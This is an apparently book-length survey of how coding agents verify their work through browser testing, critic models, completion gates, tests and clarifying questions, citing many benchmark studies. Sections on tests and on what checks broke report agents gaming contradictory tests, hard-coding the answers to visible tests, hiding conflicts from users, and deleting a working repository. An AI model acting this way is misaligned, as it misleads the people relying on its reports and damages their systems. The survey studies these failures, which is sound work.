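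Lopopolo's team at OpenAI turned to this kind of feedback when Codex was producing code faster than the engineers could try it out. In the setup Lopopolo describes, every change gets its own running copy of the application. Codex controls that copy through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface behind the browser's built-in developer tools. Codex takes a snapshot, follows the steps a user would take, watches for browser events and takes a second snapshot. Then it edits the code, restarts the application and repeats the steps until they run cleanly.

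Each copy also has its own logs, metrics (measurements over time, such as response times) and traces (records of how long each part of a request took), which the harness deletes when the task ends. Codex searches these with standard query languages, so an engineer can ask for things that ordinary tests rarely cover, such as a start-up time below 800 milliseconds, or no step longer than two seconds in four important user journeys. Codex can measure the time, change the code and measure again.

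Given a bug report, Codex can record a video of the bug, fix it and record a second video of the program working. An engineer can then see what changed without reading the code. Lopopolo warns that this depends on the project's structure and tools and shouldn't be expected to work elsewhere without a similar investment. He gives no figures for how often Codex used the browser or the logs to turn a failed change into a successful one.

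### Anthropic's game maker

The best-known demonstration comes from Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026). The engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent and to a group of three, all using the model Claude Opus 4.5. He asked for a program for making retro 2D games, with editors for levels and sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects), behaviours for the characters and a mode for playing the games.

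| | Single agent | Planner, builder and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Play mode | characters appear, but the keys do nothing | the player can move a character through a level |

The single agent's program looked plausible at first. It had a sprite editor with a live preview, and the game screen showed a score and the player's health. But the arrow keys and the space bar did nothing, because the code that defined the characters wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game.

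In the other run, a planner expanded the sentence into a specification with 16 features, divided into ten stages. Rajasekaran told the planner to leave out technical details because an early mistake in them would carry through to everything built on them. Before each stage, the builder proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator, a separate model session, objected to weak tests or missing cases. The two exchanged files until they agreed on a list of criteria, which had 27 items for the level editor.

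The evaluator then used Playwright to operate the running program and check each criterion. It also graded the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and a low grade on any of these sent the work back to the builder. Among the bugs it found were these:

- A tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the mouse drag started and ended.
- The Delete key didn't remove a selected character, because the code required two values to be set and a click set only one of them.
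- Users couldn't reorder the frames of an animation. The server had a rule for addresses ending in a frame number, listed before the rule for the address ending in "reorder". It therefore tried to read "reorder" as a number and returned an error.

The last of these, a real counterpart to the shop's dead button, had passed the unit tests, according to *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two members of Anthropic's Applied AI team (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026).

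At first the evaluator was far too lenient. It would identify a real fault, decide that the fault wasn't serious and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and changed its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable to him. Even then the finished program had faults. A character that jumped onto a platform sank into it, and one level had a wall too high to jump over.

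The comparison is weak evidence that browser feedback works. Each setup was run only once, and the person who judged the results had designed the more elaborate setup and tuned its evaluator. The three-agent run also had a detailed plan, agreed criteria, repeated review and 22 times the budget, any of which could explain why its game worked. Anthropic didn't test a single agent with $200 to spend, or a $9 agent told to play the game before finishing. The second test would be especially interesting because pressing an arrow key once would have exposed the fault that ruined the single agent's game.

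The bug list is better evidence than the comparison because it shows that an agent operating the program found specific faults, including at least one that the unit tests had missed. It doesn't show how many a cheaper check would have caught. Prabaker presents the three-agent setup as an expensive experiment, not as an efficient way to build software.

### The music program and where its money went

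Rajasekaran later had a simpler version of the harness build a program for composing, recording and mixing music in the browser. This version used the newer Claude Opus 4.6, dropped the stages and called the evaluator only after the builder had finished a complete version of the program. The run took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70.

In the first report, the evaluator praised the program's appearance but found that several central features were display-only. Users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no controls. After the next round of building, the record button still switched on and off without recording anything from the microphone. A screenshot wouldn't reveal that fault, and neither would a test that only checks whether the button changes state.

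The evaluator's three sessions cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The two rounds of building that followed its reports cost $42.77, compared with $71.08 for the original build. A team that adds this kind of check should therefore budget mainly for the repairs. There was no single-agent run for comparison, so it is unclear what the same agent would have produced for $124.70 without an evaluator.

### Controlled studies of clicking through web applications

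Liang and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that Anthropic's comparison lacks. They took 20 web applications from a benchmark that supplies a description and human-written tests for each. A test pairs an action, such as "post a product", with the result a user should see. Every agent received the tests as text. Agents in the comparison group built the application once and stopped. The others worked in a loop, fixing the failures that a testing agent found by trying each feature in a browser. The researchers tried three forms of the loop: testing after each feature, testing after the whole application was built, and letting the coding agent decide when to test.

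| Building model and harness | Testing model | Score without loop | Scores with the three loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3, minimal harness | MiniMax M3 | 65.1% | 80.9–87.3% |
| MiniMax M3, OpenCode | MiniMax M3 | 72.0% | 88.8–89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 83.2–91.5% |
| Qwen3.5, minimal harness | Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 70.6–79.8% |
| Qwen3.5, minimal harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 81.8–84.4% |

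The score is the share of tests passed, with half credit for a partial pass. The first two models gained 15.5 to 23.7 points, much more than with most of the practices examined so far. Qwen3.5 showed no reliable gain when it also did the testing. It often operated a page incorrectly and then reported the failure as a fault in the application, so the coding agent spent its five repair rounds on features that already worked. Replacing only the testing model produced gains of 6.8 to 9.4 points, though only one of the three gains was significant at the 5% level.

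Even a better tester raises false alarms. Liang and colleagues checked their tester on ten small applications, each in a working version and a version with one deliberate fault. It reported a failure in all 20 checks of the faulty versions, but also in five of the 20 checks of the working ones. In one case, the test required clicking a calculator's "add" button, and the tester searched for the word "Add" when the button was labelled "+".

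These false alarms make the large gains harder to interpret. In the loop, the agent repaired each application against the same human-written tests later used to score it, and another model-driven browser agent did the scoring. An agent that responds to a false alarm by relabelling "+" as "Add" could raise its score without improving the calculator. The agents in the loop also had extra attempts, which may account for part of the gain. The experiment shows that an agent can use browser reports to meet written requirements, but it is a less reliable guide to how much better the applications would seem to a user who hadn't written any.

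Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, asked what browser observations add when the agent already sees test errors. Their benchmark has 50 web projects, each with 20 tasks that build on one another. After a failed attempt, an agent normally gets the test errors and one more try. WatchPoint has a model write two short scripts and adds their output to the errors. One script inspects the page in a browser, and the other examines files and the server.

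With MiniMax M2.7, agents repaired 57.6% of the failed tasks when WatchPoint added browser observations to the test errors, and 45.1% with test errors alone. Only 66 tasks got the extra observations, so chance could explain the difference. With WatchPoint, the share of all tasks solved rose from 26.6% to 28.1%. With the stronger GLM-5, the share fell from 44.5% to 37.7%, which is also within the variation between runs. In some of the failures, the script had inspected the wrong address and returned irrelevant observations. A precise test error may also already contain most of the information the agent needs, so browser observations would add little.

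Yang and colleagues also found that the observations should stay close to what the script measured. In an early version, a model interpreted the observations before passing them on. It invented a page title and server errors, and the number of tasks solved at the first attempt on a calculator project fell from 11 to 4 out of 20. The later version passed on only measured values, such as the page's layout setting.

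### What pictures and video add

Screenshots help most when the fault is visible. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that removing browser-rendered feedback lowered a small model's score for appearance from 58.05 to 54.34, but its score for interaction by only 0.46. In *Coding with Eyes* (2026), which tested programs with graphical interfaces, giving the model a screenshot of the bug it was repairing made the interfaces look better but raised the share of tasks solved only from 27.64% to 28.29%. A screenshot of the shop's order page wouldn't have helped with the dead button, because the button looked like a working one.

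Games depend more on what appears on the screen. *GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 333 tasks in Godot, a program for making games, and used fixed tests to check the results. All the agents could run Godot, but some also received a tool for taking screenshots of its editor and instructions for recording video of the game. GPT-5.4 solved 41.1% of the tasks without these aids and 52.0% with them, a gain too large to attribute to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 28.8% to 34.8% and Gemini 3 Pro from 50.1% to 53.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell slightly, from 45.4% to 44.1%. The aids also made GPT-5.4 up to 3.3 times as expensive to run. GPT-5.4 Mini in Codex solved 43.2% of the tasks with video alone and 39.0% with both video and screenshots.

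Agents with access to pictures differ in how often they use them. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) counted how often agents looked at the rendered game while building it. Kimi K2.6 looked about 21 times per task, Claude Opus 4.7 about 14 times and GPT-5.5 about twice. The counts alone don't show whether looking more often produced better games.

In *AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Codex recreated animated web pages from videos, and it gained more from studying the original closely than from checking its own page. Codex tended to shrink nine frames of a video into one image and work from that. Telling it to examine the frames at full size too raised its appearance scores by 7.3% to 22.0% and its animation scores by 11.6% to 15.6%. Letting it also record its own page and compare the recording with the original raised the animation scores by another 4.0% to 7.0% but hardly changed the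 appearance scores.

An agent may also fail to work out what to change by comparing two views of a page. In *LiveWorkspace* (2026), GPT-5.2 had one attempt to make a page match a design. It repaired 11.8% of the discrepancies when it received records of the target and the current page, and 46.3% when it also received a list of the differences. With screenshot feedback, it left about 15 newly defective elements per page, compared with about five when it had the list. This suggests that a developer can help by describing the difference, such as "the price should be below the photo, and it's beside it", instead of only pasting a screenshot.

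### Taste, sound and movement

Some qualities, such as visual design, can't be checked against an expected value. In a separate set of runs, Rajasekaran tried to improve the design of websites by giving a builder and an evaluator the same four written criteria: coherent design, originality, craft and usability. In each round, the evaluator opened the page, took screenshots, scored it and wrote a critique. Runs lasted five to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. In the tenth round of one run, the builder replaced its conventional site for a Dutch art museum with a 3D gallery that had paintings on the walls and doorways between the rooms.

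The scores generally rose before levelling off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. Even the first versions, made before any feedback, were better than designs made without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from the written instructions and not from looking at the page. The evaluator's scores also partly reflected Rajasekaran's own taste, since he had calibrated it with examples he scored himself. When the criteria described the best designs as "museum quality", the sites began to resemble each other.

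The evaluator could set the tempo in the music program, enter a melody and confirm that the controls worked, but it couldn't judge the music because Claude couldn't hear it. People who listened thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

An agent can only partly check movement in a running application. Prabaker and Wilson compare an agent in a browser to a person who opens their eyes for a moment, sees a still picture and closes them again before acting. The agent can tell that a character has moved after a key press, but it may miss a stutter between two pictures. Video reduces this problem, although agents usually break video into still frames too.

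An agent also can't learn what the owner wants by running the program. The agent that mistook the order date for the delivery date when it tested the lamp's return would have made the same mistake in a browser, and the shop would have accepted the return.

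## Self-checking and review by a separate model

Coding agents often don't run their programs to check their work, even when they can. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, counted how often seven models checked their edits in ordinary Terminal-Bench runs. After a turn that changed a file, the agent ran a recognisable check before its next edit or the end of the run only 6.2% to 13.6% of the time, depending on the model. Including checks made in the same turn as the edit raises the range only to 7.3–16.5%. These figures understate how much of their work agents check, because an agent that writes five files in five turns and then tests them together is counted as checking only one of the five edits.

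A harness can ask for more checking at four points. Suppose the agent is adding the "Return this item" button to the online shop:

- With an initial instruction, the harness adds a few sentences to the prompt before the work starts. They tell the agent to run what it changes the way people will use it, and to fix what is wrong.
- With a reminder, the harness adds a message during the work. After the agent edits the order page, for example, the message tells it to open the page before continuing.
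- A completion gate takes effect when the agent reports that the button is finished. The harness doesn't end the loop, but sends the agent back to check its work.
- With a critic, the harness starts a separate model session once the agent has finished. The critic gets the request and the agent's changes, tries the button and returns its findings, and the agent makes the repairs.

In the first three cases the agent checks its own work. A critic is a second model session, so it fits the idea of a single agent only loosely. It is included here because it only gives feedback to the one agent that builds, as Anthropic's evaluator did for the game maker.

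### Seventeen designs on two benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 versions of these checks: two initial instructions, three reminders, eight completion gates and four critics. The mildest gate was a request that the agent reread its changes. The harshest was a message that "an automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete", although no such pass had taken place. The harness sent this message whether the work was right or wrong, then accepted the agent's next attempt to finish.

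The critics could run anything in the agent's environment but were told not to change the work. Two of the four saw only the task and the changes, while the other two also read the full record of the agent's session. In each pair, one critic started from the task's requirements and the other also tried to disprove the agent's claims. Each critic reported once, and the harness accepted the agent's next version without a second review.

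The researchers selected 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about as many from SWE-bench Verified, including tasks that models usually, sometimes and rarely solve. They planned three attempts per task for each model and design. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap model from Alibaba, where most of the researchers work. Without a check, the seven models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table gives the range of average gains in percentage points and the cost as a multiple of the cost without a check.

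| Check | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench Verified | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminder | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gate | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 for rejections | 1.48–1.56 for rejections |
| Critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

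Rejections are expensive because the agent keeps working. It typically took another 12 to 19 steps after a rejection, compared with four to six after a request to inspect its changes. The critic itself costs little because it runs on Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs about a sixth as much as Qwen3.7-Max for input and less than a quarter as much for output.

Two of the gates could also fire early, once the agent had used 80% of its time, which left time for repairs. Firing early raised the average gain from a false rejection from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench. An early request to recheck the work, without the false rejection, gained 4.8 and 4.1 points at only 1.13 and 1.20 times the normal cost. Zhang and colleagues advise against gates in general, but the early recheck request looks like a reasonable choice for a team without a critic.

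The gains over no checking may be too high. All 17 designs have a positive average gain on Terminal-Bench, and both Qwen models gained from every one. Any kind of checking may help these models, but an unlucky baseline would produce the same pattern, because nearly all the designs are compared with the same one. On SWE-bench, the researchers also adjusted the set of tasks after seeing baseline results, partly to include tasks with room for improvement. If they then used the same runs as the baseline, some tasks were included because the models had been unlucky on them, and scores on those tasks would tend to rise on a second attempt even without checking.

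Comparing the types of check with each other mostly avoids this problem. On average, the four critics gained about four points more than the eight gates on Terminal-Bench and about three more on SWE-bench. This advantage is smaller than the table's last row suggests, but it costs less than the rejections.

### Gains and losses by model

The changes differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. The next table gives each model's lowest and highest change across the eight gates and across the four critics.

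| Model | Gates, Terminal-Bench | Critics, Terminal-Bench | Gates, SWE-bench | Critics, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +3.6 to +15.5 | +10.7 to +19.0 | −5.7 to +4.6 | −1.1 to +4.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +4.0 to +13.3 | +6.7 to +13.3 | −6.9 to +4.6 | +2.3 to +5.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | −3.6 to +3.6 | 0.0 to +9.5 | −2.3 to +13.8 | −3.4 to +5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +3.6 to +17.9 | 0.0 to +14.3 | −9.2 to +5.7 | 0.0 to +6.9 |
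| DeepSeek V4-Flash | −10.7 to +6.0 | 0.0 to +7.1 | 0.0 to +10.3 | −3.4 to +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −7.1 to +1.2 | −1.2 to +8.3 | −6.9 to +5.7 | +13.8 to +20.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −2.4 to +7.1 | +5.4 to +11.9 | +2.3 to +12.6 | +6.9 to +13.8 |

One extra success raises a score here by a little over a point, so a change of four or five points for one model could easily be luck. The overall pattern is more reliable. Scores fell in 27 of the 112 combinations of gate, model and benchmark, but in only five of the 56 with a critic.

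Kimi-K2.7-Code accounts for much of the critics' gain on SWE-bench. Its solve rate rose by 14 to 21 points with a critic, but never by more than six when it checked its own work. Without Kimi, the critics' average gains would be only 1.9 to 4.8 points.

Initial instructions and reminders also had mixed effects. An instruction to verify, added to the user's request, lowered Kimi's score on Terminal-Bench by 8.3 points but raised MiniMax's score on SWE-bench by 8.0. The one consistent benefit of reminders was that agents wrote fewer output tokens, on average 14% to 25% fewer on Terminal-Bench and 7% to 10% fewer on SWE-bench.

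More review raised the pass rate further on Terminal-Bench. One critic and one round of review gave a pass rate of 62.7% at $0.47 per attempt. Four critics working separately gave 65.8% at $0.62. Four rounds in succession gave 66.1% but cost $0.77, because the agent had to resume work between rounds. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%, so the right amount of review also depends on the model.

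### What the checks found and what they broke

Zhang and colleagues describe ten cases in detail and compare each with a run of the same model on the same task without the check. The cases, which they picked as illustrations, show how checking can help or go wrong, but one pair of runs can't show that the check caused the difference.

In one task, MiniMax had to save a list of the links in a network, following a rule for how to write each link's direction. Without an instruction to verify, it looked at the files, counted the rows and submitted the list with the directions reversed. With the instruction, it went back to the rule and corrected the file.

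The same instruction hurt Qwen3.7-Max on another task, which was to set up a server that publishes a web page whenever someone pushes new code. To prepare for one more test, the agent deleted the code repository, including the working deployment hook, the script that does the publishing. It tried to rebuild both, but the final version failed. Kimi also failed this task after a completion gate. It had pushed test content to the live pages and left it there. Both agents passed the task when they ran without the extra check.

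A safer instruction would tell the agent to test on a copy or restore the original state afterwards. The critics had such a rule, under which they could write throwaway tests only in a temporary directory.

Agents can also check the wrong property. DeepSeek V4-Flash had to speed up a slow database query. After several reminders, it cut the running time from about four minutes to 0.76 seconds and confirmed that the output was identical. But to pass, the query could take at most 5% longer than the grader's own solution, which took 0.61 seconds. On another task, Kimi had to make a document fit its page width by replacing words with synonyms from a list. It confirmed that the document compiled without warnings but missed that some of its replacements weren't allowed.

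A critic's clearest success came when Qwen3.7-Max translated an old COBOL program for recording sales into Python. The agent had compared the two programs on valid and invalid sales and found no difference. The critic then tried a sale that pushed an account's balance below zero. The Python program wrote a minus sign that the original file format had no room for, which shifted the rest of the record one place to the right. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed.

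A model can sometimes find an overlooked case without a fresh session. MiniMax had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contain an IP address, and it assumed that the date always comes after the address. A critic exposed the mistake by trying a line with the date first. In another run, a gate's false rejection led MiniMax to test its pattern further and find the same mistake itself.

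### Games, 3D scenes and other visual work

Hidden tests can't measure whether a game is fun to control or a 3D lamp looks like metal, so Zhang and colleagues built VisualBench, which has 18 tasks, including a brick-breaking game, a spreadsheet, a simulated piece of cloth and a stormy ocean. People from a company data team compared two results for the same task and model, one made with an added check and one without. The raters didn't know which was which, and the interface placed the results left or right at random. For each task they followed a list of things to try, such as shaking the cloth hard to see whether it settles.

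Net preference is the share of comparisons that a design won minus the share it lost. The reported net preference was −3.2 points for both the initial instruction and reminders, and +2.7 for an early gate. The four critic designs scored between +13.2 and +23.8.

Most of that lead comes from one model. With a critic, Qwen3.8-Max reached a net preference of +71 to +92 points, while no other model exceeded +28. Without Qwen3.8-Max, the averages for the four critic designs fall to between about +4 and +13. Qwen3.8-Max may have made some regular, obvious mistake that any critic would catch, but the preferences alone aren't enough to confirm this. The remaining advantage is larger than for any of the self-checks, and all seven models had a positive net preference with critics that saw only the changes.

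Requiring the critic to look at the rendered result raised the net preference from 21.2 to 23.8 points for critics that saw the changes, and from 13.2 to 21.6 points for those that also read the session. For anything that moves, these critics had to take screenshots at two moments and compare them, since a frozen animation looks fine in a single screenshot.

### A fresh context or a second model

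One reason to have a new session check the work is that, by the time an agent finishes, its context window is full of its own interpretation of the task. In the online shop, the agent's test contained the same wrong assumption about delivery dates as its code. A reviewer that has read only the shop's terms and the code might try an order with two different delivery dates. For this reason, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends giving the reviewing session the finished work and none of the history.

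A second model might also help because its knowledge and habits differ from the builder's, so it may not make the same assumption. Zhang and colleagues can't separate these two explanations, because their critic always had a fresh context and was always a different model from the builder. Its instructions were also much longer than the gates' and required it to list every requirement and test each one. They did not test a critic with the same instructions that used the builder's own model in a fresh session.

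Their results partly test the first explanation. If the builder's reasoning misleads a reviewer, critics that read the whole session should do worse than critics that don't. They did worse on VisualBench but better on Terminal-Bench, with gains of 8.4 and 9.5 points compared with 5.9 and 6.9, and there was no clear pattern on SWE-bench. Reading the session also raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% on the coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes. This is sensible because it costs less, but there is only weak evidence that hiding the session improves the review.

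Song, who also wrote *Cross-Context Review*, later obtained a similarly weak result in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing and scored reviewers by F1, which combines the share of the errors they found with the share of their findings that were right. The model that had produced the work scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, not a significant difference. Song had earlier reported a clearer advantage for the fresh session, but has since excluded one set of reviews because the records may not be genuine model output.

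Song also tested reviewers from other companies. One review by the original model in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model in fresh sessions found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested code review on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a program, and a new session of the same or another model read it and wrote the final version. The reviewer couldn't run anything. The reviewer's ability explains much of what the study found.

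| Writer | No review | Review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs by 12.9 points when it reviewed them, so review can help even without a second model. Claude's review helped GPT-5.5 more, fixing 26 programs and breaking five. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. A reviewer that is weaker at the task therefore doesn't help just because it is a different model. Letting Claude write the program alone was the best use of the two models and cost $0.23 per problem. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's programs cost $0.44 per problem and solved slightly fewer.

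The critic in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues was cheaper than most of the agents it reviewed but still helped them, most likely because it could run their code. It also reported faults without rewriting the code, so an agent could reproduce a fault before changing anything, as Qwen3.7-Max did with the COBOL program. A critic's verdict on whether a program is correct deserves less trust, since the ten models that reviewed finished code in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) could barely tell wrong programs from correct ones.

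False objections are a particular risk. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote automatic checks for tasks without seeing any solutions, and the finished checks erred mainly by rejecting correct work. If a critic makes the same mistake, the agent may break something that was right. A team can reduce this risk by requiring every objection to include the input the critic tried, the result it got and the requirement that the result violates.

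### Tests that the agent can see or change

Many self-checks end with the project's own tests, which the agent can read and often edit. An agent can pass these tests without doing the task. Suppose one of the shop's tests wrongly requires the code to refuse a return on day 14, even though the terms allow returns that day. An agent told to follow the terms and make every test pass can't do both. It should report the conflict, but it could instead write code that breaks the terms, or change the test.

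*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents pass tests by violating the task description or tampering with the tests. The researchers altered tests from existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. An honest solution has to fail such a test, so every pass shows a violation or tampering. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had changed a single expected result, even though it was instructed to stop and report a faulty test. On short contest problems with the same kind of change, it passed only 2.9%.

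The models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones still differ widely. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small Python tasks with one contradictory test each. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that a task counts as accepted when all tests pass.

| Model | Runs in which the agent satisfied the wrong test |
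|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 240 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 |

Most of these agents left the test file alone and changed their own code to pass the wrong test. Protecting the tests from edits would therefore have prevented only a few of the violations. In 97% of these runs, the agent's reasoning showed that it had recognised the conflict. Telling the user only that all tests pass would be true but would not warn them of the problem, and the models differed in how often they explained it clearly. Kimi K3 did so in 70 of its 83 cases, GPT-5.6 in 19 of 103 and Gemini in none.

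The instructions were ambiguous, so the agents were partly choosing between two conflicting orders. Ozer and Nti added instructions to give the specification priority, leave any test failing if it contradicted the specification, and explain why. In 280 further runs with all seven models, no agent satisfied the wrong test.

That line is useful and easy to add to an instruction file, but it may work less well in large projects. When Zhong and colleagues replaced loose wording with strict wording, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% on one set of contest problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the matching SWE-bench tasks. Nobody has yet shown whether current models still have this weakness in larger codebases when the instructions state the priority explicitly.

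Correct tests can also mislead if they cover too little. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 30 programs, ranging from a small data reader to an operating system. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the hidden tests combined them. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap tended to grow with program size. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts worked separately but didn't share the information they needed. The shop's return button had the same kind of fault.

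Zhao and colleagues call this difference a "reward hacking gap", but they found on inspection that deliberate gaming of the tests was rare and that most of the programs with large gaps were incomplete. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also notes that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of gaming.

Automatic selection can make rare cases of test gaming matter more. In one run, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version only recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the harness kept it because its visible score was higher.

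Giving the agents more visible tests that combined features shrank the gap for the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it for the compiler by 25 points. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests completely brought violations close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Making the tests read-only kept the feedback and prevented edits, though agents could still write code to fit a wrong test. A team can combine the two approaches by letting the agent read and run most of the tests and hiding a few for a final check.

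An agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let models that found a contradiction end the task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests then fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

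## Human direction and correction during the work

When an agent stops to report a contradiction, it needs someone to resolve it. People also set the goal, fill in requirements the request left out, approve or change a plan, correct the agent while it works, and judge the result. The same information can reach the agent at any of these points, but acting on it usually takes more work the later it arrives.

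### One vague request

Suppose the owner of the online shop tells the agent to "add discount codes". The owner expects customers to be able to combine a welcome code with a summer-sale code but doesn't say so, and the agent assumes each order can use only one code.

If the agent asks beforehand whether customers can combine codes, the owner only has to answer "yes" to clear up the misunderstanding, and the agent sets up the database to store several codes per order.

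The agent might present a plan instead. The owner can then correct a mistake with a sentence, but only after noticing it. An owner who doesn't know that a `discount_code` column would hold a single code won't see the mistake in a plan to "add a `discount_code` column to the orders table." It would be much easier to notice if the agent wrote "Each order accepts one code."

An owner watching the agent work may see that the checkout page has room for only one discount code and interrupt. The agent then has to redo the page and the database, but it hasn't started on the confirmation emails or the refunds. If the owner noticed only after the launch, the agent would have to change all four and convert the orders customers have already placed. It could also miss a place that still handles only one code. If the refund calculation subtracts only the first code, a customer who used two codes on a lamp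 and returns it gets back more than they paid.

Some decisions are better left until there is something to look at. Once the checkout is finished, the owner may realise that a large empty box for discount codes prompts customers who don't have one to leave and look for one, and ask for a small link instead. Few people would think of that when answering questions before the work starts.

### Agents that can ask questions

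*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking questions helps an agent on 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent started with an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client as many questions as it liked, and then had to build the software without further contact. A task counted as solved only if the program passed every hidden test. The researchers also ran two of the models without questions and with the complete requirements.

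| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

These gains are far too large to be due to chance. But the scores of agents that couldn't ask questions probably understate what they understood. The tests call each program in a specific way and require a specific output format, and these agents had to find those details in the task's files or guess them. A program that did what the client wanted could still fail because of its output format.

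The agents also stopped asking questions too soon. On average, each of the nine models in the main experiment ended the conversation with only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements fully disclosed. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 67% of the tasks.

The agent sometimes understood a requirement but didn't meet it. For 6% to 8% of the requirements, depending on the model, the agent described the right behaviour in a separate test of its understanding but wrote code that failed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if its historical data was malformed, but its code turned the malformed data into a valid empty list and continued running.

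Li and colleagues' simulated client was unusually helpful, because another model checked each answer and sent back faulty ones. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) instead simulates a busy colleague who answers only one of several unrelated questions and leaves most implementation details to the agent. With a colleague like that, the agent should ask only about things it can't find in the codebase, such as whether codes combine.

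Earlier models seldom asked questions unless the prompt required it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model shorten the problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, mainly by removing code samples and error messages. Agents solved up to 74% more of these tasks when the prompt required them to ask questions than when they had to work alone. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it achieved with the full reports. Those models are now out of date, but the experiment shows that an agent that asks no questions may still have misunderstood the request.

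### Requirements that arrive over several turns

People often reveal what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested how this affects a model's answers. The researchers split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39%. On writing Python functions, GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6%.

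When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. The models tended to write a full answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on that answer when the real requirements arrived. Their best runs got only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

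Repeating all the requirements at the end raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% it reached with the original instruction. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to ask the model for a consolidated version of everything they have told it and paste that into a new conversation.

The 15 models are now outdated, and they worked without a coding agent's tools. *Found in Conversation* (2026) repeated the test with five small open models and found that training them on their own answers to fully specified instructions could close most of the gap. Developers therefore seem able to train this weakness away, at least in small models and on short tasks.

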